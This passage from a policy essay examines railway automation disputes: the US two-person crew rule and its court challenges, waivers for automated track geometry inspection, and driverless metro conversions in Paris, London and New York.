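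In May 2019, under the first Trump administration, the regulator withdrew the proposal. It said that its accident data did not establish that one-person operations were less safe, that one-person crews might have contributed to the industry's improving safety record, and that a minimum would impede automation. It also declared that its decision overrode state crew-size laws. California, Washington and Nevada sued, and in February 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the decision. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size* explains that the main reason was lack of proper notice, because the regulator had proposed a two-person minimum and then blocked states from requiring more than one person.

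The regulator proposed a minimum crew size again in July 2022. It received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour. Such comments are a poor guide to public opinion, because organised groups with jobs at stake have the strongest reason to write. But many of these came from train crews describing particular incidents. The final rule appeared in April 2024 and took effect on 10 June.

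### What a railway has to show

The rule requires two crew members by default on every train it covers, but allows two kinds of exception. Which exception applies depends on the size of the railway and whether the train carries hazardous materials.

| Railway and operation | What it must do to run with one person |
|---|---|
| Regional or short line, already running one-person trains for at least two years before the rule | Notify the regulator, adopt safety procedures, fit an alerter |
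| Regional or short line, starting one-person trains without hazardous materials | The same |
| Regional or short line, starting to carry hazardous materials with one person | Apply for special approval and wait for the decision |
| Any large (Class I) freight railway | Apply for special approval and wait for the decision |

If the driver stops responding, an alerter sounds an alarm and eventually applies the brakes. The rule does not cover some operations, including certain tourist and passenger trains and trains that an operator drives by remote control.

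To get special approval, a railway must describe its plan under 15 headings, such as the route, maximum speed, train length and weight, and the hours the driver would work alone. It must also submit a risk assessment that lists each hazard of removing the second person, estimates the risk and explains how the railway will reduce it. The public then has 60 days to comment. The regulator grants the request if it finds the operation "as safe or safer" than one with two people, and normally decides within 120 days. It may attach conditions, and approved railways must report their safety data every year.

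The 2022 draft had required only that the plan be "consistent with railroad safety". The new wording gave a clearer baseline, as the regulator said, but it also changed the standard from an acceptable level of risk to a comparison with existing crews. In exchange, the final rule dropped the draft's complete ban on one-person crews for hazardous materials.

Accident statistics alone could hardly ever show that one-person crews are as safe as two-person crews, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that two-person trains have one serious accident every 10 million train-miles. If a railway runs *n* miles with one-person crews and has no serious accident, the highest accident rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ *n* per mile. The railway would need 30 million miles without a serious accident to bring that rate down to one in 10 million.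 A route with 20 trains a day, each running 200 miles, would take about 20 years to cover that distance. Even if one-person crews were exactly as safe as two-person crews, the railway would have only a 5% chance of covering it without a serious accident.

Proving that one-person crews are slightly more dangerous is just as hard. Over 30 million miles, a 20% higher risk would mean an average of 3.6 accidents instead of 3, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

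The rule asks for a reasoned assessment rather than statistics of this kind, and the regulator judges whether the assessment is good enough. Large railways do not run one-person trains, so they have no record of their own to offer and would have to argue from short lines, foreign railways or engineering analysis. They told the court that the standard was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", but the majority said they had offered no support for this claim. Yet when a judge asked about it at the hearing, the government's lawyer said the agency expected two-person crews to remain the norm.

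### The case for one person and the case for two

The railways' main technical argument is that positive train control (PTC) already protects against many of the driver errors a conductor might catch. They also note that lone drivers are common on freight trains abroad. The Kellock commission made a similar comparison in the 1950s, remarking that only in North America did three men ride in the cab. But some American freight trains are now nearly three miles long, far longer than European ones, so foreign experience is a weaker guide to what one person can handle.

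The economic argument against the rule is that automation could give trucking companies an advantage in labour costs if trains had to keep two people, according to a study that the railways' trade association submitted to the regulator. When the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021, the association complained of "20th century staffing rules" at a time when the Department of Transportation was promoting automated driving on the roads.

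Unions answer that the conductor does things PTC cannot, and the regulator identified eight safety functions of a conductor that PTC does not perform. Someone has to walk back along a stopped train to find a fault or set the hand brakes, and if the train is blocking a road crossing, someone may have to uncouple the cars to let an ambulance through. Firefighters worried that a lone driver might fail to tell them what a burning train was carrying. A former driver described a small child on the track who did not respond to the horn and bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and got the child to move.

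Other comments said that a second person can notice when the driver is tired or ill, and can catch mistakes. Some crews said new equipment had made this more important because screens now take up so much of the driver's attention. The 2026 safety advisory on restricted speed, which covers seven collisions, gives that worry some support. But as far as the court ruling shows, most of those arguments rest on incidents in which a second person helped, and nobody has counted the incidents in which one distracted the driver or made no difference.

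The railways overstate their evidence too. According to Railway Age, they told the court that the record showed one-person crews to be "just as safe as — and possibly even safer than" two-person crews. In 2019 the regulator had found only that its data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. Since the biggest railways do not use one-person crews, that finding is weak evidence of what would happen if they did.

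One-person operation counts as technically easy automation on some small railways, where it is already routine. But on a three-mile train carrying chemicals, part of the conductor's work still has no proven substitute.

### Who has to prove it

On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld the rule by two votes to one. Six railways and two trade associations had challenged it, arguing mainly that the law lets the regulator issue safety rules only "as necessary", so the regulator must first show that a rule is essential. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, writing for the majority, read the phrase as giving the regulator discretion over when to act, and as requiring only that a rule be reasonably related to safety.

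The majority then found that the regulator had given good enough reasons for caution. Trains had grown longer, and the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. Research had raised concerns about the mental demands on a lone driver. PTC was new and still had outages. Public comments described accidents that a second person had prevented or made less serious. The majority quoted a 2009 opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, that an "agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee," and reasoned that waiting for statistical proof would mean waiting for crashes.

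Judge Elizabeth Branch, dissenting, argued that the regulator had reversed itself on nearly the same evidence. An American agency that changes a policy must explain why, and must explain more fully if its new findings contradict the old ones. The majority held that this duty did not apply because the Ninth Circuit had cancelled the 2019 order, leaving no policy to change. *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, highlights the interesting question of what remains of an agency's position after a court strikes it down. Branch's answer seems better. The Ninth Circuit removed the order's legal force without questioning the regulator's conclusion that the data did not support a two-person minimum, and the regulator itself said in 2024 that it had changed its position.

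The majority also said that the regulator had explained the change well enough even if the duty applied. Branch found that most of the supposedly new developments were old. The evidence on longer trains came from a study published in May 2019 with data from 2008 to 2017, and the evidence on new technology came from a 2009 report that the regulator had already considered. Human error had increased, but the regulator had not linked the increase to crew size. Since the large railways run their main lines with at least two people, many of those errors must have happened with a second person on board. The rule cites no accident that happened because a train had one person instead of two.

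Branch's other objection was about cost. In 2016 the regulator had estimated that a two-person rule could cost up to $27.7 million over ten years, including some extra wages. In 2024 it put the cost at $6.6 million and left out wages, reasoning that a railway could avoid them by winning approval. The majority pointed out that wages, after exceptions, had made up only $2 million of the earlier estimate, so omitting them explained little of the drop. The majority was right about the two estimates, but neither is much of a guide to what large railways could save by dropping conductors. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, 66 conductors would cost $6.6 million in one year, and the large railways employ thousands.

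The regulator did not put a value on the benefits either, because it lacked the data. It had been able to do so for PTC, finding in 2004 that maintenance alone would cost more than the safety benefits were worth, and it did not require the system nationally until Congress ordered it to. It adopted the crew rule on its own judgement, without being able to estimate how many lives the rule would save.

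Neither side could show whether, or by how much, a second person makes a freight train safer, so the outcome depended on who had to prove their case. In 2019 the regulator expected supporters of a minimum crew size to show that one-person crews were dangerous, and it dropped the proposal when they could not. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit expected the regulator to justify overriding the states, so the lack of data counted against the regulator. The 2024 rule puts the burden of proof on the railways. The Eleventh Circuit then added a second burden, because anyone who challenges a safety rule in court must show that the regulator was unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that it was probably wrong.

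It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the railways, because they have the operating data, they would keep the savings, and a mistake could burn down a town. But a large railway cannot build up a record with one-person trains until it has approval, and approval is hard to win without a record. A trial on one line, with conditions and published results, would provide that record, and the special approval process allows for one.

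Support for the rule crossed party lines. The Biden administration wrote it after the first Trump administration had rejected a similar one. The second Trump administration defended it at oral argument in June 2025, where a Justice Department lawyer appeared alongside the conductors' union, SMART-TD (2025). The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET) publicly thanked President Trump after the ruling. The National Taxpayers Union, which had filed a brief against the rule, expected the railways to ask all twelve judges of the court to hear the case and then to appeal to the Supreme Court (*Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1*).

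BLET wants Congress to write the requirement into law, because a later administration could withdraw a regulation. It also wants the law to name a certified driver and a certified conductor, so that railways could not fill the second place with someone else. If Congress passed such a law with no process for approving exceptions, a large railway could not run a train with one person, however good its safety record.

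## Automated track inspection and the fight over human inspectors

No large American railway runs one-person trains, but since 2018 several have tested having machines do more track inspection and people do less. To send inspectors out less often, they needed a waiver, which is a regulator's temporary, conditional permission to depart from a rule. The machines were much better than people at one part of the job but could not do the rest. Railways, unions and regulators then spent seven years arguing over whether that justified fewer human inspections.

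### What the machine measures and what the inspector sees

A track geometry system measures the position of the rails. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), a proposed rule, lists the main quantities as gauge (the distance between the rails), alignment (how straight they run), crosslevel (the difference in height between them) and profile (how level they are). Sensors on a railcar or locomotive take the readings at normal train speed, and a computer compares them with the legal limits. The proposed rule would require a reading at least every two feet, close to a wheel carrying at least 10,000 pounds. The weight matters because track that looks sound when empty can sink or spread under a train.

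An inspector usually drives along the line in a hi-rail vehicle, a truck with extra wheels that fit the rails, and gets out to check anything suspicious. Inspectors look for blocked drainage, rotten ties, missing spikes, worn switches, objects on the line and cracks in joint bars, the steel plates that bolt two lengths of rail together. Twelve senators wrote in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025) that inspectors learn to spot 17 kinds of problem besides those in track geometry.

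Tony Cardwell, who heads the track workers' union, calls the machine "a glorified tape measure" in The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. In the same article, Mike Rush of the railways' trade association responds that the machine still picks up symptoms of other problems, because rotten ties or shifting stone will eventually move the rails. That is true of slow decay, but a cracked joint bar or a fallen tree may not move the rails before a train arrives.

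The federal track standards date from 1971 and require a visual inspection of busy main lines twice a week. They never banned automated inspection machines, and every large railway uses them. But a railway that bought geometry cars still had to pay for just as many visual inspections, and its inspectors' trucks still took up track that trains could have used. The rule slowed the saving in labour but not the spread of the machines. Measuring track geometry is technically easy by the definition used here, but inspecting track as a whole is not.

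Replacing some visual inspections with machine inspections is an old idea. Since the 1970s, a waiver has allowed the Long Island Rail Road, a commuter line, to inspect its track visually once a week and run a geometry car four times a year, as the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) noted in the letter granting the latest national waiver. The regulator treats commuter railways separately because their equipment and operations differ from those of freight railways.

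### BNSF's pilot and its figures

In 2018 the regulator let BNSF reduce visual inspections on seven stretches of line in rural Nebraska and Wyoming, totaling 1,348 miles. According to Stephens (2024), in *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*, inspectors went out twice a month, once a week or three times a week, depending on the location and type of track. They spent the time they saved on trouble spots such as switches. The D.C. Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge to the pilot program.

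In July 2020 BNSF asked to extend the scheme to its whole network. It told the regulator that inspectors had found 4,796 geometry defects while covering 39.2 million miles of track. Over the same period, geometry cars had found 64,657 defects while covering 97% fewer miles, or about 1.18 million. The rates per 100 miles are:

People: 4,796 ÷ 39.2 million × 100 ≈ 0.012

Machines: 64,657 ÷ 1.18 million × 100 ≈ 5.5

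The machines found about 450 times as many defects per mile as human inspectors did. That ratio exaggerates their advantage, because repeated inspections of the same track add miles without adding defects to find. Suppose that each month one defect appears on a stretch that an inspector drives eight times and a geometry car covers once. Either could find it, but the car's rate per mile would be eight times the inspector's. The totals are a fairer comparison, and there the machines found 13 times as many defects.

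BNSF's comparison also covered only track geometry, which is all the machines measure. It left out the switches, drainage and joint bars that took up much of the inspectors' attention, and it did not separate dangerous defects from minor ones.

The figures must come mostly from the rest of the network, where BNSF had not reduced visual inspections, because inspectors would have had to drive the pilot's 1,348 miles of line about 29,000 times to cover 39.2 million miles. The figures are strong evidence that railways should run geometry cars, which BNSF could already do as often as it liked, but they provide almost no evidence about whether fewer visual inspections are safe.

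### The derailment at Joplin

On 25 September 2021 an Amtrak train derailed at 77 mph on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana. Three passengers died and 49 people needed treatment. Inspectors were still covering the line twice a week, and a geometry car had checked the curve there five times between mid-July and 1 September without finding a defect. An inspector who drove over it two days before the accident also recorded no defects.

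The National Transportation Safety Board's *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 7 on BNSF Railway Track* (2023) attributes the derailment to a combination of worn rail, a joint that sank under load, unstable ground and misaligned track. None of these conditions alone broke the federal limits. The rails moved sideways mostly on the day of the accident, so the board thought the required periodic inspections were unlikely to have caught the misalignment.

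The board warned that automated inspection "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track". It thought an inspector on foot would probably have noticed the failing joints. The inspector responsible for the curve had worried about the joints but had not walked the curve since autumn 2020. He was working about 13 hours a day, and on his last trip over the curve he had 126.8 miles to cover. The board concluded that he probably lacked the time to walk it, because the required drives already filled his week.

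That finding partly supports the railways, since an inspector with fewer compulsory drives would have more time to walk. But fewer drives would help only if the railway kept its inspectors and gave them that time. The board wanted more automation with no loss of human inspection. It recommended that large railways fit all their trains with sensors that detect when the track gives a rough ride, because such a sensor could have given a warning that afternoon.

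According to the board's accident figures, track problems caused 97 reportable derailments on American main lines in 2021, and geometry accounted for 35 of them. The other 62 had causes such as broken rails or faulty switches, which geometry systems do not measure directly.

### Refusals and a court order

In January 2021 the regulator declined to extend BNSF's scheme to the whole network but allowed it on 4,635 miles of the route between Chicago and Los Angeles for five years. BNSF could ask to add other routes if that went well. In mid-2021 it asked for another 4,717 miles, including the Chicago to Seattle route, which passes through Joplin, and reported that the rate of geometry defects on the Los Angeles route had fallen by 63% in a year. Norfolk Southern, an eastern freight railway, had cut its defect rate nearly fivefold in a trial, according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad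 implementation of improved track and train inspections*.

Frequent measurement and prompt repair should produce these improvements with or without fewer visual inspections. Several railways never went below the legal minimum of visual inspections during their trials, so those trials could not show the effect of doing so. Norfolk Southern did offer one relevant piece of evidence, saying that conditions the machines cannot detect also improved during its 18-month trial because inspectors had more time for them.

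The regulator refused both companies' requests in 2022 because it wanted its advisory committee to agree on a national approach first. The committee's working group met about 11 times over five years before giving up, and the regulator closed the task in March 2024 without a recommendation. The twice-weekly rule stayed in force without an agreement, so the unions had little reason to compromise.

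BNSF challenged the regulator's refusal to widen its waiver in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In 2023 the court told the regulator to explain its decision better, and the regulator refused again in a longer letter. On 21 June 2024 the court ordered it to widen the waiver. Smith (2024) wrote for the majority in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* that none of the regulator's reasons held up.

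The regulator had argued that the advisory committee should settle the matter, but the committee had already failed to do so. The regulator had also argued that BNSF had not shown that a wider waiver would improve safety, but the law requires only that a waiver be in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety". The regulator's other objection was that the machines miss drainage, joint bars and switches. It knew that when it granted the earlier waiver in January 2021, and it did not explain why it now gave the point more weight. Finally, the court held that the regulator had promised to expand the waiver if BNSF met certain conditions, and noted that the regulator did not claim BNSF had missed them.

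The difference between "improve" and "consistent with" decided who bore the burden of proof, as in the dispute over crew size. If BNSF had to show an improvement, missing evidence counted against it. Under the court's reading, the regulator had to explain why a wider waiver would be unsafe.

Judge James Graves agreed that the refusal was unlawful but objected to the order to expand. In his view, the 2021 letter had promised only that BNSF could apply for more track. His reading better fits the letter, which said that BNSF "may petition" to add territory. But sending the case back again would have meant a third round on a request that was already three years old.

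In October 2024 the regulator proposed two rules. One would have made railways run geometry systems at least three times a year on most main lines, in addition to all the visual inspections. The regulator said every affected railway was already doing at least that much. The new burden was a requirement to act within an hour of the machine detecting a defect, which the regulator expected would take 94 extra maintenance workers. *FRA NPRMs Target Automated Track Inspection, Defect Remediation and Waivers* (Worrell) reports that the other rule would have restricted waivers for automated inspection. *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (Lassen, 2025) reports that it would have required railways to ensure that automated inspection did not eliminate jobs. Unlike the concern about switches and drainage, that condition could have blocked a waiver even if the machines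 could do the entire job.

### The waiver of December 2025

In April 2025, after the change of administration, the railways' trade association asked for a waiver covering all its members. The regulator granted a more limited version on 5 December 2025 and opened it to every railway, including commuter lines.

| | Standard rule | What the railways asked for | What the regulator granted |
|---|---|---|---|
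| Visual inspection of busy main lines | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Geometry system | Optional on most lines | Monthly | Monthly |
| Time to act on a geometry defect | At once, if an inspector finds it | 72 hours, or 48 if serious | 24 hours, or at once if serious |
| If the track exceeds the defect limits | No such limits | Back to the standard rule after two months | Back to the standard rule the next week |

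"Act" here means repairing the track or protecting trains from the defect, usually by slowing them down. The time allowed starts only when a trained employee has reviewed the machine's data, and the railway must complete that review promptly.

The limits are 2.0 defects and 0.1 serious defects per 100 miles tested. Federal standards sort track into classes by top speed, and freight trains may run at up to 60 mph on class 4, 40 mph on class 3 and 25 mph on class 2. A defect is a geometry fault bad enough to drop the track at least one class, and a serious defect drops it at least two. A serious defect on class 4 track would therefore lower the freight speed limit from 60 mph to 25 mph or less.

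After each machine run, the railway must calculate both rates by Saturday. If either is over the limit, visual inspections return to twice a week starting the next inspection week and stay there until both rates are back within the limits. The regulator does not have to open a case or prove that anything is unsafe. The railways had wanted to keep the reduced schedule unless they exceeded the limits for two months in a row.

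Each railway defines the groups of lines to which the limits apply, and a larger group can have more serious defects before the old schedule returns. A rate of 0.1 per 100 miles is one serious defect per 1,000 miles. In a group of 220 miles that the machine tests once, a single serious defect gives a rate of 0.45 and restores the old schedule. A group of 12,000 miles could have 12 serious defects, all on the same bad stretch, and keep the reduced schedule everywhere.

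A larger weakness of the automatic return is that it depends entirely on track geometry, which the machines measure well. The danger of fewer visual inspections is that railways will miss other defects. If joint bars cracked or drains blocked because no inspector was there to notice, the geometry defect rate could stay low until the rails moved or a train derailed. Other conditions partly address this. Railways must report any derailment on waiver track within 24 hours and submit monthly data, which the regulator will publish. The regulator can also pause the waiver for any railway, even one that has met every condition.

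Cardwell (2025), in *BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision*, credited these limits to his members, who had sent the regulator photographs and reports of defects that machines miss. The regulator did say that the proposed cut in visual inspections was the most common concern in the public comments. It plans to review the results after a year and consider a further cut. The waiver expires in December 2030.

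### The first months

Union Pacific started using the waiver on 29 March 2026, on about 2,200 miles of track. BNSF followed on its southern lines in April and its northern lines in July, with almost 24,000 miles in all. CSX started in July and Norfolk Southern in August. By July the waiver covered nearly a third of the track of the largest railways, according to BMWED, the track workers' union.

Both sides have claimed the data support them. The BMWED union's letter *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) reports that in the first month inspectors found about 3,573 defects and machines about 454. That comparison is as lopsided as BNSF's in 2020, because it counts defects of every kind for inspectors but only geometry defects for machines. The records the railways filed before reducing inspections allow a better comparison, using the union's own counts.

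| Railway | All defects found by people | Geometry defects found by people | Geometry defects found by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |

The machines found more geometry defects than human inspectors did at both companies, but far fewer than 200 times as many, the figure the union says the railways have used in the policy debate. The ratio was less than five to one at BNSF. Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reports a ratio of five to one since March. Almost 98% of the defects that human inspectors found were not geometry defects.

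People also found at least 42 serious geometry defects at BNSF, compared with 10 for the machines. Inspectors may find more of these because they check the track more often and so are more likely to reach a fast-developing fault first. At Union Pacific, 14 of the 35 defects that machines found were serious, and people found only 16 geometry defects of any severity. The counts of serious defects are too small to show which method finds them better, but they weaken even the claim that machines have made people unnecessary for geometry inspection.

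Three of Union Pacific's routes exceeded the limit for serious defects in the first month, so it had to bring back the twice-weekly inspections there. Its ten groups of lines average only 220 miles, much less than BNSF's, so each breach could have come from a single defect. The union also found that BNSF had left more than 1,000 miles untested and Union Pacific more than 100.

The union reported three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver routes in little more than a month. The company said in September that track faults had caused no derailments there. Both statements can be true, because many derailments have other causes. But five months without a track-caused derailment is weak evidence of safety, because those routes make up less than 3% of the large railways' track. At the 2021 national rate, they would have about one such derailment at most in that time.

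The full five-year trial could produce much better evidence. Waiver track would normally have about 32 track-caused derailments a year, if a third of the 97 in 2021 is a fair guide. A 20% increase would add about six, which is within the usual year-to-year variation, so the review after the first year would probably miss it. Over five years, the increase would total about 32 derailments on top of an expected 160, which chance would rarely produce. Derailments are common enough for data to settle the question, unlike the serious accidents in the dispute over crew size.

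Congress could end the trial before then. The Secure Tracks Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would write the twice-weekly inspections into law and keep the machines as a supplement.

The trial also depends on railways reducing visual inspections, and the regulator has said it will not count data from a railway that doesn't. In October, after the fourth derailment of the year near Altoona, Pennsylvania, Norfolk Southern said it had not reduced visual inspections in that region and was using the machines only to supplement them, according to Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). Union Pacific says it inspects more than the waiver requires, and that its coverage rose from 17,000 track miles in March to 29,000 in June. Twice-weekly inspection of its waiver routes would total about 19,000 miles a month, so if the June figure covers visual inspections on those routes, the company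 was inspecting them more often than before the waiver. The union, however, says it has confirmation that Union Pacific cut visual inspections to once a week.

The savings may be too small to make railways hurry. The inspector at Joplin covered an average of 73 miles a day. At that pace, dropping one inspection a week on all of BNSF's waiver track would free about 65 full-time inspectors. If each costs $100,000 a year, the company would save $6.5 million a year, plus the value of the track time. The twice-monthly schedule that the railways asked for would save about 50% more.

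## Driverless metros in Paris, London, New York and Washington

A computer can do all the driving in a metro tunnel, whereas machines can do only part of a track inspector's job. Computers already drive trains in Paris, London, New York and Washington, though the cities differ in how many staff still ride on them.

| Line | Staff on a train that a computer drives |
|---|---|
| Paris, Lines 1, 4 and 14 | None |
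| London, Victoria line | Driver |
| Washington, all lines | Driver |
| New York, L line | Driver and conductor |

### Paris: automating old lines without closing them

RATP, Paris's public transport operator, first tested automated driving in 1952. By 1979 computers drove the trains on 90% of the Paris metro, with a driver still on board. In 1998 RATP opened Line 14, the world's first high-capacity line with no staff on its trains, according to its brochure *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2026). The French dissertation *Les rapports exploitation-maintenance et la gestion de l'innovation technologique à la RATP* records that RATP had made two full-automation projects compete and picked Line 14. A new line was easier to automate first because engineers could design its stations for platform doors and no drivers worked there yet.

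Line 1, the oldest in Paris, carries about 750,000 passengers a day. RATP converted it without a major closure, in about 13,500 separate jobs, mostly at night. Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012), a progress report that RATP gave to the regional transport authority, sets out the order of work. Crews finished raising 51 platforms in November 2010 and installing doors on 54 in April 2011. New signalling followed in November 2011, when driverless trains began sharing the track with trains that had drivers.

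RATP made the mixed system very cautious. The software braked the trains whenever it could not interpret a situation, and controllers cut the power to the line when in doubt. Engineers lifted the safety restrictions one at a time. When a new kind of fault appeared, staff had to work around it until the supplier changed the software. RATP admitted that these workarounds caused tension with staff. It planned to go fully automatic at night from March 2012, at weekends from July and all day from December.

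The company needed three agreements with staff and two amendments to complete the conversion without interrupting service. It moved drivers to other lines as the driverless trains arrived. By early 2012, 95% of Line 1's drivers had only recently qualified. RATP also added 42 operations supervisors and 16 line assistants, and gave newly qualified supervisors 144 days of training. The drivers had a strong bargaining position. The sociological study *Conducteur electrique* places them at the centre of RATP's labour relations since the Second World War. But more than ten other lines still needed drivers, so the company could offer them the same job elsewhere.

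Converting Line 4 of the Paris Métro to driverless operation took ten years. RATP and the regional authority decided on the conversion in 2013 and gave Siemens the signalling contract in 2015, according to Railway Gazette. The project cost €480 million for 14 km of line. RATP's *Inauguration ligne 4* (2024) describes the changeover. Trains ran automatically without passengers from June 2022, outside peak hours and with a supervisor. Passengers boarded the first four driverless trains that September, and RATP replaced the remaining trains in stages until the end of 2023. Crews installed 1,062 platform doors, and each one worked when service resumed the morning after it was installed.

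According to an account attributed to the French business magazine Capital, this slow pace was deliberate. RATP's managers supposedly had a thirty-year unwritten agreement with the unions to automate only one line at a time, and inflated the cost of automation by adding new trains and station tiling to the budget. An unwritten agreement can't be checked directly, but the dates fit. Line 1 was complete in 2012, the decision on Line 4 came in 2013, and the contract for the next conversion, Line 13, came in August 2025, after Line 4 was complete. Siemens Mobility's *Contrat ligne 13* (2025) dates the decision on Line 13 to December 2022, and RATP expects to finish by 2035.

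The dates also fit explanations that involve no agreement. The same specialists can move from one conversion to the next, and RATP sent 52 of Line 1's old trains to Line 4, which tied the two projects together. The claim about costs is partly right, since the Line 1 programme included renovating 17 stations and renewing the track and power supply. But RATP was replacing equipment that was wearing out, and it made sense to do that work together. The agreement is unconfirmed, and if it existed, it would explain why Paris converted its lines one after another, but not why each conversion took years.

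### What Paris gained for its money

The largest measured gain is in capacity. International Railway Journal reports that automation cut the shortest interval between Line 4 trains from 105 seconds to 85, which raises the maximum from about 34 trains an hour to 42, a 24% increase. New signalling would have delivered some of that increase with drivers still on board.

RATP also says that regularity rose from 79% to 98% after automation and that energy use fell by 15%. The 79% baseline looks low. On Line 1, RATP ran 92.8% of its planned peak service in 2009 and 91.5% in both 2010 and 2011. The peak figure fell to 79.1% in November 2011, the month RATP introduced driverless trains. If the baseline comes from that month, the real gain was closer to seven percentage points than nineteen. RATP also has a commercial interest in the result, because its subsidiary RATP Dev bids to run driverless metros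 around the world.

Driverless trains also make service easier to adjust. On the evening of 9 January 2012, the RER A suburban line broke down and its passengers crowded onto Line 1. RATP ran 32 trains instead of the scheduled 16 between 20:15 and 22:00. A line that needs a driver for every train can do that only if enough spare drivers are on duty.

Wages alone probably would not repay the cost of Line 4. At a 5% discount rate over 30 years, €480 million is equivalent to about €31 million a year. Suppose that all 52 trains ran 20 hours a day, that each driver spent 1,100 hours a year at the controls, and that a driver cost €60,000 a year. The line would need:

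52 × 20 × 365 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 345 drivers

Removing all the drivers would save about €21 million a year, two thirds of what is needed to recover the cost of the conversion. The real saving is smaller, because few metros run every train all day and RATP has moved some staff into stations. The conversion pays for itself only if the extra capacity and reliability are worth at least €10 million a year, or if part of the €480 million replaced equipment that was due for renewal anyway. RATP did not have to determine whether it would, because Île-de-France Mobilités, the regional authority, paid the full cost.

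### London: a government in favour and an operator against

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, made the same comparison for its whole network and rejected driverless trains. It wrote the business case in August 2020, during funding talks with the government, and Aslef, the train drivers' union, received a leaked copy that October. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* reports that converting the network would cost more than £7 billion and leave TfL £5.6 billion worse off after counting operating savings and extra revenue. Those gains would repay only about a fifth of the cost.

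According to CiTTi Magazine's *Autonomous London Underground network too costly, states leaked TfL report*, TfL thought driverless trains could offer "reasonable value for money" if they came with a wider upgrade of a line and its trains. Even then, it rated the case for them much weaker than the case for keeping a driver in the front cab. The case is weaker because passengers gain most from platform doors, step-free boarding and ordinary automatic driving, as Hawkins (2020) explains in *Driverless Trains on London Underground*. TfL can provide all of these with a driver on board, so removing the driver adds little.

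TfL had a reason to make the costs look high, because Boris Johnson, then prime minister, wanted to make driverless trains a condition of its funding. But a separate estimate for one part of the work also suggests that conversion is expensive. TfL's *Platform Edge Doors* puts the cost of doors on the Central line at £371 million, or about £3.5 million for each of 107 platforms. Only £145 million of that is for the doors themselves. Strengthening and levelling the platforms would cost £181 million, and moving existing equipment £45 million.

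The main physical difference between the London and Paris metros is their platforms. NRI Digital reports that the platforms on Paris's Line 1 were at similar levels, while London's vary between stations in height and distance from the train. Some driverless lines also have walkways beside the track that passengers can use to leave a stalled train. London Reconnections' *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* argues that passengers are an even bigger problem, because they break small rules on every journey and London lacks systems to deal with people forcing their way onto full trains. Paris also has crowded trains, and it installed platform doors to deal with the problem.

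Aslef opposed conversion on the same financial grounds as TfL. Finn Brennan, its organiser on the Underground, said TfL's own evidence showed there was no economic case (AOL, *Driverless Tube trains would cost £7 billion, claims leaked doc*, 2020). Drivers would lose from automation whatever it cost, so the union's agreement with TfL adds little evidence about the costs.

The government's June 2021 funding settlement still required TfL to help look for a business case for driverless trains on the Piccadilly line and the Waterloo & City line, a two-station shuttle. TfL had abandoned that work by March 2024. Mayor Sadiq Khan said conversion "would cost billions of pounds on each line", according to Time Out's *TfL has officially axed plans for driverless tube trains in London* (2024).

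The policy had not changed by early 2026. *What is GoA?*, a post on the personal blog CLondoner92 (2026), adds that the mayor plans no unattended trains on the new Elizabeth line either, because a driver has to manage the change between signalling systems. It also mentions a projection of about £21 billion for converting the Bakerloo, Central and Waterloo & City lines. The source is weak and the figure is three times TfL's 2020 figure for the whole network, so it deserves little weight unless it includes new trains and signals.

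TfL dropped the idea of driverless trains because of the cost, so nobody found out whether the drivers could have blocked it. Railways that wanted to automate usually faced a reluctant government or union, but in London the government wanted automation more than the railway did.

### New York: the fight over the second person

New York's dispute is about the conductor, who opens and closes the doors, makes announcements and helps passengers in an emergency. Most metros give these jobs to the driver. Eric Goldwyn's team at New York University surveyed more than 400 metro and commuter lines in 36 cities outside the United States. Fewer than 6.25% used two-person crews, according to the Marron Institute's *Transit Costs Project Questions Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways*. The survey did not compare accident rates, but it shows that one person can routinely run a metro train. By the definition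 used here, the conductor's door duties are technically easy to automate or pass to the driver.

New York tried running trains without conductors on the L line between Manhattan and Brooklyn, where it was installing computer-based control. The Transport Workers Union handed out leaflets against the plan, and its local president, Roger Toussaint, called it "a gamble, a dangerous gamble", according to METRO Magazine. On 19 June 2005 the L began running without conductors at weekends and after midnight, leaving the driver to work the doors with the help of a television screen. Labor Notes' *Subway Automation Threatens Jobs and Safety* quotes a driver who expected the authority to drop conductors entirely and feared the loss of nearly 3,000 jobs.

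The union took the matter to arbitration. In August 2005 the arbitrator, Richard Adelman, ordered conductors back onto the L, and in February 2006 he ruled against the authority again. Toussaint called the second ruling a victory for safety, but Newman (2006) reports that Adelman based it on the contract, which allowed one-person trains only under strict conditions, such as shorter trains and quieter hours. Adelman therefore did not have to decide whether one-person trains were safe.

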